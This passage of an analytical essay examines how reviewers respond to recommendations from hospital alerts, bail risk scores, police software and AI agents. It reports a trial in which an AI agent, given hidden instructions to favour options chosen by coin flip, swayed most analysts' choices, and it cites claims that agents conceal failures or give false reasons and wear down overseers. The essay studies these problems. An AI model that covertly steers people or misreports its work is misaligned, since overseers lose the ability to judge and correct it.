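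Another intervention in the trial suggested alternatives to antibiotics on the doctor's screen without asking for a reason. It did not clearly outperform the control condition, which is weak evidence that the interruption alone does not explain the effect of accountable justification. The trial cannot separate the effort of typing a reason from the expectation that colleagues would read it, because accountable justification always involved both. Doctors could also have avoided the alert by entering a different diagnosis, which would have made the improvement look larger than it was.

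The effect faded when the alerts stopped. According to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), the inappropriate prescribing rate in the justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while the rate in the control practices fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. The effect of the remaining intervention, peer comparison, lasted better. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes this intervention as a monthly email comparing each doctor's rate with those of the lowest prescribers. After the emails stopped, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%.

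Northwestern Medicine's *Can Interventions Reduce Antibiotic Overuse?* reports the researchers' suggestion that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of doctors' professional self-image, while accountable justification depended on the prompts. If writing justifications had taught doctors when antibiotics work, more of the improvement should have lasted. The requirement seems to have mainly restrained doctors at the moment of ordering. That restraint is still useful, and Jeffrey Linder, one of the researchers, suggests in USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

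Doctors' justifications often contain little detail, even when colleagues can see them. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) collected 560 of them from three similar pilot projects in Chicago for *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*. The entries averaged 28.7 characters. Three physicians read them without the rest of the record and rated the clinical appropriateness of about 65% as uncertain.

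Reviewers found the justifications for some types of decision easier to judge than others. They were uncertain about only 2 of the 38 justifications for prostate and urine tests in older patients, compared with 252 of the 331 for opioids. "Cloudy urine with odor" is enough to show that a doctor is ordering a test the guideline advises against. "Severe sciatica pain" does not show whether the patient had already tried a milder treatment. An entry such as "has tried 4 other therapies" would show this, and someone could confirm it from the chart.

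Accountable justification probably works mainly by leading doctors to cancel orders, and a cancelled order leaves no written reason. The record contains reasons only from doctors who went ahead, so the quality of those reasons is a poor guide to whether requiring them works.

### Complaints that exposed broken alerts

Override comments can also reveal faults in the system. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reading the comments noticed that some doctors sounded furious. Hospitals keep these comments for audit, but nobody responsible for the alerts had been reading them routinely. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated all 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments (*Cranky comments*, 2019). They read a sample of comments on each rule and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic.

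The team classified 62 of the rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the patient's chart. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of the 282 in use, and the true share may be higher because the team did not investigate rules with few comments.

One rule was supposed to warn doctors when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that the potassium level was normal. The team found that the alert also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood sample was damaged. Correcting the rule cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. The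 comments on that rule included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The alert appeared because the software filed carvedilol under a different drug class.

The team also tested quick ways to find the faulty rules. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented put 8 faulty ones in the top 20, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Ranking them by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 in the top 20. A simple machine-learning classifier found 17 but needed much more preparation. Partners decided to have its staff read every comment, and now sends them a daily email with the angry ones highlighted.

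Override counts can show which alerts to investigate but seldom what is wrong with them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The team could not explain the rise from the dashboards and found no logical errors when they checked the software. They connected it to the end of universal masking for COVID-19 only after interviewing staff.

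### Readers, volume and checkable facts

The override comments at Partners averaged 25 characters, slightly fewer than the Chicago justifications, so length does not explain why the Partners comments were so useful. "On carvedilol" is a claim about the patient that anyone with the chart can confirm or refute in a minute. "Benefits outweigh risk", a common entry in Chicago, is longer but contains nothing to look up. A promise can be checked, but only later, by going back to the chart as Slight and colleagues did.

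Someone also has to read the reason, preferably someone who can act on it. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many menu options committed the doctor to a future step or passed responsibility to another person, who often could not see the entry. They recommend alerts that let the doctor take the promised step immediately. A doctor who says she will monitor potassium could then order the test from the same screen, and the order would be better evidence than her promise. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) drafted a standard set of reasons for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Standard options would make hospitals easier to compare, but they would not ensure that anyone reads the entries.

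When a system demands too many reasons, nobody can read them all and doctors have little cause to write good ones. The Riyadh hospitals, for example, demanded a reason about 4,500 times a day, and their inpatient system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. The comments that Aaron and colleagues collected came to about 55 a day across a whole hospital network, few enough for a small team to read. Doctors wrote them voluntarily, usually because something had annoyed them. Demanding a reason only for disagreement also makes it quicker to agree, so a hospital that wants honest overrides has to demand reasons rarely.

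## Bail and police risk scores where only disagreement needs a reason

In some decisions about people's liberty and physical safety, courts and police forces, like the hospitals, require a reason only for disagreeing with a recommendation. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law recommended releasing most arrested people without payment, and judges had to give a reason only if they decided otherwise.

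### Two words over the phone

Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. American judges often require money, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. Before a Kentucky judge decides on bail, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail, checks the answers and the criminal record, and calculates a risk score, according to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013).

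The economist Alex Albright, who studied what happened next, explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that the score came from a checklist that added points for things like a missed court date or a pending case. A total of 0 to 5 points meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, 6 to 13 a moderate risk, and 14 to 24 a high risk. The officer described the case to a judge by phone, giving the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

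House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, made the risk level a compulsory part of the call and recommended bail without money for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It left the checklist unchanged and recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. According to Albright, a judge had to give the officer a reason for overriding the recommendation but not for following it, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

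This duty seems to come more from court practice than from the wording of the law. Under the main section, *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), courts "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front. The section requires written reasons only when a court refuses a defendant the $100 credit towards bail for each day in jail. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) requires them when a court refuses to release certain drug defendants who would probably receive probation if convicted. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required the reasons in those drug cases to be "specific to the defendant".

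A judge could write "flight risk" about any defendant. The checklist already estimates whether a defendant will miss court, so a judge who says "flight risk" about someone rated low-risk shows that she disagrees but doesn't explain why. She may know something that the checklist leaves out, such as a one-way plane ticket. Or she may accept the rating but disagree with the state's policy because she believes defendants with that rating should have to pay bail.

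Disagreement over policy was probably common. The checklist rated 90% of Albright's cases low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had set bail without money in only 32% of cases. The state recommended bail without money for scores below 14, but it would have had to limit that recommendation to scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing.

### A small effect that faded

The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law in 2018. As The Intercept (2020) reports, she found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. Judges "were going back to their prior ways," she said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

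The release rate changed even less. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4. This increase was smaller than the 13-point change partly because some defendants whom judges excused from paying would have found the money anyway.

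Neither figure shows why judges gradually returned to their earlier practice. They may have learned that nobody questioned "flight risk" as a reason, which would have made overriding the score very easy. They may also have seen released defendants commit new crimes and become more cautious.

### The effect of the recommendation alone

Stevenson measured the combined effect of all the law's changes. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The law had also told police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from the data. Albright used high-risk cases as the comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them.

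| Cases | Share given bail without money, for comparison | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% before the law | 15 points |
| Close to the cut-off between moderate and high | 16% just above the cut-off | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% before the law | about 15 points |

After the law, defendants near the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money if they were rated moderate rather than high risk, although a score of 13 predicts almost the same behaviour as a score of 14. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, when judges already heard these labels and more of the high-risk group had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points that can be attributed to the recommendation.

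Some judges may have ignored risk levels until the law made officers mention them. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap between the two levels was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimate near the cut-off to as little as 4.6 points. The recommendation therefore increased bail without money by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. The estimate is imprecise because the data cover less than three months before the law.

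Judges may have received some recommendations for the comparison group too. Kentucky Pretrial Services wrote in 2013 that its officers also recommended supervised release without money bail for high-risk defendants. If they did so throughout the period, Albright measured the effect of adding the legislature's recommendation to the officers' own.

Most judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation told them little new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less damaging to judges. In Albright's model, a judge weighs the harm of jailing someone against the public anger she will face if she releases a defendant who then misses court or is rearrested. Suppose she counts the prospect of jailing a defendant as a loss of 5 units and a rearrest after release as a loss of 50. She will demand money bail whenever the chance of a rearrest is above 10%. If being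 able to say she followed the state's recommendation halves the loss from a rearrest to 25, she will demand money bail only when the chance is above 20%.

Albright does not measure blame directly but gives suggestive examples. New York City judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

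Other explanations fit the Kentucky data too. Judges may simply have obeyed a statute that used the word "shall". They also had to give reasons for overrides from the time the recommendations began, so the study cannot show whether judges responded to milder consequences for their mistakes or to the extra work of disagreeing. In the latest abstract of the paper, Albright writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which covers both.

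Incorrect recommendations can also influence judges. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines which found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, their errors affected the sentences judges imposed.

Kentucky judges still often departed from the recommendation, and a reason that takes two seconds to say is a weak deterrent. Adding 15 points to the earlier 31% puts the share released without payment at about 46%, so judges demanded money or ordered detention for roughly half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without payment.

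### Overrides for Black and white defendants

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier project by Albright, found that judges did not follow the recommendation equally for Black and white defendants with the same scores. The Intercept reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. In slides for the later study, Albright also reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The main text of the 2025 paper does not include this comparison.

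Albright found the disparity by comparing decisions with scores. It is strong grounds for suspecting bias but does not prove it, because judges may have known relevant facts that the checklist did not cover, and those facts may have been more common in one group. Specific reasons could help an auditor decide whether the judges were biased, but a reason as general as "flight risk" could not. The court data that Albright used also do not show what the judge and the officer discussed in any individual case.

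Even good reasons for every override would not have shown why judges followed the recommendation in similar cases. Suppose a judge overrides the recommendation and requires money bail from a Black defendant because he has no steady job. An auditor would want to know whether she released white defendants who also had no steady job, and why. Nobody would have asked her to explain those releases, because they followed the recommendation.

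### When disagreement is worth the trouble

*Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on European guidance, warns that a support tool can gradually become the decision-maker if disagreeing with it takes more justification than agreeing.

Let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *D* be the blame or guilt she bears for a wrong final decision, and *c* the time and trouble of justifying an override. If she makes a wrong decision by following the system, she can put some of the blame on the system, so she bears only *kD*, where *k* is normally between 0 and 1.

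If she accepts the recommendation, her expected cost is *pkD*. If she overrides it, she pays *c* for certain and *D* if the recommendation was right, so her expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Overriding is cheaper for her when

*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*D*(1 + *k*)).

| Situation, with *D* = 100 | *c* | *k* | She overrides when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, full blame either way | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
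| Reason needed only for overrides | 20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same, with half the blame for following | 20 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Equally costly reasons for both, with half the blame for following | cancels out | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In the third row, a reviewer who thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong will still accept it, and the log will record her decision as agreement. If *k* falls below 0.2 while *c* stays at 20, the threshold rises above 1, and she will accept even a recommendation she knows to be wrong. This happens whenever writing the justification is a greater burden to her than the blame for going along with the error (*c* > *kD*).

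Requiring reasons for both choices removes *c* from the comparison but leaves the shared blame, so the threshold falls only to 0.67. It also burdens everyone, and the hospital menus showed how easily compulsory reasons become empty. The threshold would return to 0.50 only if whoever judges the reviewer also blamed her as much for following a bad recommendation as for making the same mistake herself. Mock-jury studies of radiologists are one way to test whether people do.

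The formula assumes that the reviewer has already looked at the case closely enough to estimate *p*. In practice, she has to decide whether to look at all. If finding an error only means that she has to fill in a form, she has less reason to search for one.

Reducing the blame for following a recommendation is not always harmful. The public sees the crimes of released defendants but cannot see which jailed defendants would have behaved well, so judges have an incentive to jail too many people. A lenient recommendation partly offsets that incentive. A harsh recommendation would strengthen it, because a judge who released someone against advice would face more blame than if she had received none.

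### VioGén and overrides in one direction

VioGén, the Spanish police system for domestic violence cases, restricts disagreement further. After someone reports violence, an officer fills in a standard questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

This is a sensible safety rule, since a mistaken reduction could leave a woman unprotected. But it makes the 95% acceptance rate from the external audit harder to interpret. An officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it, so his case counts as an acceptance, as do the cases of officers who agreed with the level and officers who never considered whether it was right.

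The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. Raising the level unnecessarily takes up police time, while failing to raise it may end in a killing. Suppose the officer faces a penalty of 10 for an unnecessary increase and 100 for leaving the level too low. With no paperwork and no shared blame, he should raise the level whenever there is more than a 9% chance that it is too low. If writing a justification adds a penalty of 20, and following the software halves his penalty for leaving the level too low, he will wait until the chance exceeds 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest amount of paperwork can discourage a precaution that takes little police time. Officers could accept 95% of the software's levels under either threshold, depending on how often it is wrong.

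Later violence would not settle the matter either. If an officer raises the level and no attack follows, the extra protection may have worked or the woman may never have been in danger. Cases in which officers accepted a low level and an attack followed are more informative, because investigators could check whether the file already contained signs of danger that the questionnaire had missed.

### The case for asking only dissenters

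One serious argument for requiring reasons only for disagreement is consistency. Without some pressure to follow a common standard, similar defendants may get different decisions depending on the judge. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66% of the time. A federal court held the county's cash-bail system unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice, and an appeals court affirmed its order.

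Another argument is that most overrides may be mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) compared judges' bail overrides with the algorithm's recommendations, using new statistical methods to allow for the unknown outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random.

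Discouraging overrides would then help on balance. In the earlier example, two reviewers each rejected 50 of 1,000 recommendations, A at random and B only when the system was wrong. If having to give reasons halved their rejections, A's wrong decisions would fall from 140 to 120, while B's would rise from 50 to 75. A court with nine judges like A and one like B would make 1,155 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases instead of 1,310. But its best judge would make more wrong decisions, and the log would show only that all the judges were overriding less.

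Kentucky's version of the duty to give reasons for disagreeing achieved little of this. Judges overrode about half of the recommendations, complied less over time, and departed from the recommendations more often for Black defendants. A longer form would probably have reduced overrides, but a reviewer's willingness to fill in a form is a poor test of whether she is right.

Requiring specific facts would be more selective. A judge who has seen a one-way ticket can say so in a sentence, while a judge acting on a hunch has to find or invent a fact. If the burden of giving a reason is 5 for the first judge and 40 for the second, with *D* at 100 and full blame either way, their thresholds for overriding are about 0.53 and 0.70, so the judge with evidence can override almost as freely as if no reason were required.

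Courts could also ask judges for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they accept the recommendation. Sampling a quarter of these cases would lower the threshold in the table's third row only from 0.80 to about 0.77, because judges could still usually agree without giving a reason. The change would mainly help auditors, who could then compare a judge's reasons for jailing one defendant with her reasons for releasing another.

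## Professional analysts whose stated reasons came from the AI

If courts asked judges to explain why they agreed with some recommendations, the explanations would help an auditor only if they were the judges' own. A reviewer can also take her reasons from the system that made the recommendation, and those reasons may be specific, true and relevant. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a trial that measured how often this happens. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. For each analyst, the researchers secretly used coin flips to decide which options the agent would favour.

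### A farm programme with no right answer

新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the task in the most detail. Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative, offers an advisory service that about 40% of its members have joined. The board wants to extend the service if it raises farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise. Nobody has told the analyst what "productivity" means. Farms also chose whether to join, so those that did may have been better run from the start.

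The analyst therefore had to make four choices before producing an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists two options for each choice, and a competent analyst could defend either one.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare, which shows what the land produces | Yield per unit of operating cost, which allows for what farms spent |
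| Comparison | Difference-in-differences, which cancels out fixed differences between farms | Levels adjustment, which does not assume that both groups were on the same trend |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, to learn what the service did for its users | The full membership, to learn what it might do for everyone |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, to describe the typical member | By production, to describe the cooperative's total output |

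Difference-in-differences compares the change at enrolled farms after they joined with the change at other farms over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for the differences the analyst can measure.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 6% but raises costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1.9%, so the board would extend the service on the first measure and end it on the second. An auditor would find no mistake in either calculation.

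Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not overreliance. Herdağdelen and colleagues chose such decisions because most research on reliance assumes there is a right answer.

### What the coin flips measured

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for an assigned option. The instructions also required it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly favoured the other option.

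The coin flips show how far the agent swayed the analysts as a group, which an approval log cannot show. If the agent had no influence, analysts would match its assigned preference about half the time, but they matched it 86% of the time across the four analytical choices.

Some of those matches were still coincidences. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its preference determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and the coin matched her choice half the time. Adding those 14 points to the 72 gives 86%.

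When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, she switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed with her. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither expressed a view nor asked about alternatives.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed small or moderate differences between such groups.

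### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending the service or ending it. The agent's position had a smaller effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one final recommendation, so the trial was too small to distinguish a modest influence from none. The researchers also tested whether the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. The estimated effect was 23 points, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

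The agent's earlier preferences seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis leaves out analysts who chose a compromise, such as a one-year trial, and other researchers should repeat it with new participants. The result is plausible, though, because the four choices largely determine the estimate, which analysts then compare with the board's threshold to reach a recommendation. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's advice about the recommendation and still be influenced by its earlier advice.

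### Reasons that would pass an audit

After the task, the researchers asked the 50 analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences.

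The analysts outside the 15% were not necessarily hiding anything. An analyst asked why she used difference-in-differences will naturally give the statistical argument, just as she would if she had learned it from a textbook. Some of the agent's arguments were probably in her textbooks, so part of the repetition may be coincidence, although the near-verbatim passages are hard to explain that way. The 52% figure concerns the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest, so some of the analysts who claimed it may have been partly right.

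These reasons are far better than the ones in the Riyadh hospitals' override menus. "This method removes fixed differences between farms" is true and supports the choice, and it would satisfy an auditor who checked it. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have chosen the other method and given an equally good reason for it. Her reason shows that the decision had a justification, but not that a second judge had considered the question. A board that reads the same argument in the agent's log and the analyst's report may therefore count one opinion twice.

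### Persuaded, or just going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", and an analyst could have written the same answer in either case. If she was persuaded, the agent's argument became her motivating reason, and she reported it truthfully. If she went along, she accepted the suggestion to save time or because she trusted the agent, and later used its argument as a ready-made justification.

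The results could mean that the agent convinced the analysts or that they just went along with it. An analyst who asks no questions may be going along, but she may also have found the argument convincing the first time. One who abandons her own view may have changed her mind or may have wanted to get on with the job. Even the agent's success in arguing for randomly chosen options does not show which happened, because both options had good arguments and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one.

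Researchers could vary the arguments to test whether analysts were persuaded by them or simply accepted the agent's preference. If analysts followed suggestions given without arguments as often as well-argued ones, persuasion could not explain much. The agent could also present the best case for both options before stating its preference. That should weaken the effect if it depends on one-sided arguments, but matter less if analysts simply defer to the agent.

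Another test would give the analyst evidence against her argument after she has made her choice. If she chose difference-in-differences, for example, researchers could show her that the enrolled farms were already improving faster than the others before they joined. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if no farms had enrolled, so an analyst who had understood the argument should now have doubts, while one who had only copied it might not see the connection. Researchers could also give her a similar problem to solve without the agent a month later and see whether she makes the same choice.

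The distinction matters less for the board than for judging the analyst. A persuaded analyst can say what her decision is based on, which is one part of understanding it. If she has heard only one side, she may still be unable to say how her decision could be wrong.

### Older evidence that people misreport their reasons

Psychologists had evidence long before AI that people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outside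 observer would.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

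Critics have narrowed these conclusions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that a participant who sees only one version of an experiment cannot know how she would have behaved in another. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, but are less accurate when asked later why they acted. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but first had an interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

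Smith and Miller's objection applies to the Anthropic trial. An analyst saw only one set of preferences, so she could not have known that a different coin flip would have changed her answer. But she could have known that the agent made the suggestion, and unlike the shoppers, she had a relevant argument to cite. The trial also differs from choice blindness because the analysts mostly remembered what they had chosen. Their accounts omitted the source of the argument, which an employer could recover from the saved conversation or by asking during the work.

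### How much the trial proves about ordinary use

The researchers instructed the agent to take sides, and an agent without such instructions may press its preferences less or describe more alternatives. Even without an assigned side, however, the agent showed preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If ten organisations gave the same model the same question, they could receive matching analyses and mistake them for independent confirmation.

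The trial used one task with synthetic data. The analysts had passed a test of causal inference but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less as analysts. An analyst who knew the industry might resist the AI more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have shaped it. This is very unlikely to explain a 72-point gap, but it is another reason for caution about the smaller effects.

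Using the agent may also have made the analyses better. Eleven of the 61 people recruited chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses, against 6% of those done with the agent, which corresponds to six out of 11 and three out of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because people chose whether to use the agent, those who declined it may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with. Even so, an organisation that bans agents to protect independent judgement may get worse analyses.

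*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied twenty professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less. These less favorable findings and the Anthropic comparison can both be true, because an agent may help most people avoid basic errors while those who delegate the most still miss the errors that remain.

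### Approving work that nobody has time to read

The farm analysts faced choices that the researchers had identified in advance, but an agent on a longer job makes many such choices without pointing them out. Four choices with two options each allow 16 different analyses, and 20 choices allow more than a million. A person who approves only the finished report accepts one of these analyses, often without knowing that the others were possible.

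In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make careful oversight unrealistic. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Agents also sometimes conceal failures or give reasons that did not drive their actions. A reviewer who repeats such an account would be recording a reason that is false as well as borrowed. The agent in the Anthropic trial was honest and did not give false reasons.

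Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) gives the figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

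| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share an employee could read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone would read more than six million words in 424 hours. Much of this output may not need reading, since agents produce drafts and intermediate steps that nobody will use. But few people can read unfamiliar code that fast, and checking it takes longer than reading it.

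Staff also have a reason to approve quickly. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's agent sessions come from agents waiting for a person. One engineer there compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the reviewer has to spend time working out which ones need her attention.

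Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the skills needed to check it. The evidence they cite for agents includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, so this claim is less certain than the problem of volume. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

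Approvals from tired reviewers could make later agents harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It proposes human decisions at points selected by risk and by whether the action can be undone, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. Requiring fewer approvals is sensible only if the evidence of reliability does not consist mainly of earlier approvals, which raise the same problem. Choosing the points by risk could also miss decisions like those in the farm task, where each choice was harmless and easy to reverse but the choices together determined the result.

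Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies including planted errors and questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Planted errors would reveal a reviewer who had stopped checking, but not one who always accepted the agent's choice between two sound methods. To address that, the reviewer could ask the agent to run the alternatives. Once the agent had written the code, running all 16 versions of the farm analysis would take little extra work. If 15 put the service above the board's threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If only eight do, the board needs to know both that the recommendation depends on the method and whether anyone besides the agent chose it.

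## Physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer

In the farm trial, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so the record does not show what she would have chosen alone. A judgement-first procedure would have required her to record her own choice before seeing the agent's. Researchers also expected such procedures to improve decisions, because people who see an answer first tend to adjust from it instead of starting afresh, which is called anchoring. A reviewer who has already recorded her own choice should also notice when the AI disagrees, and may then re-examine the case.

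*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing. Depending on the design, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

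When the AI was wrong, participants who were shown its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show how much judging first helps by itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

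### Forty heart sounds

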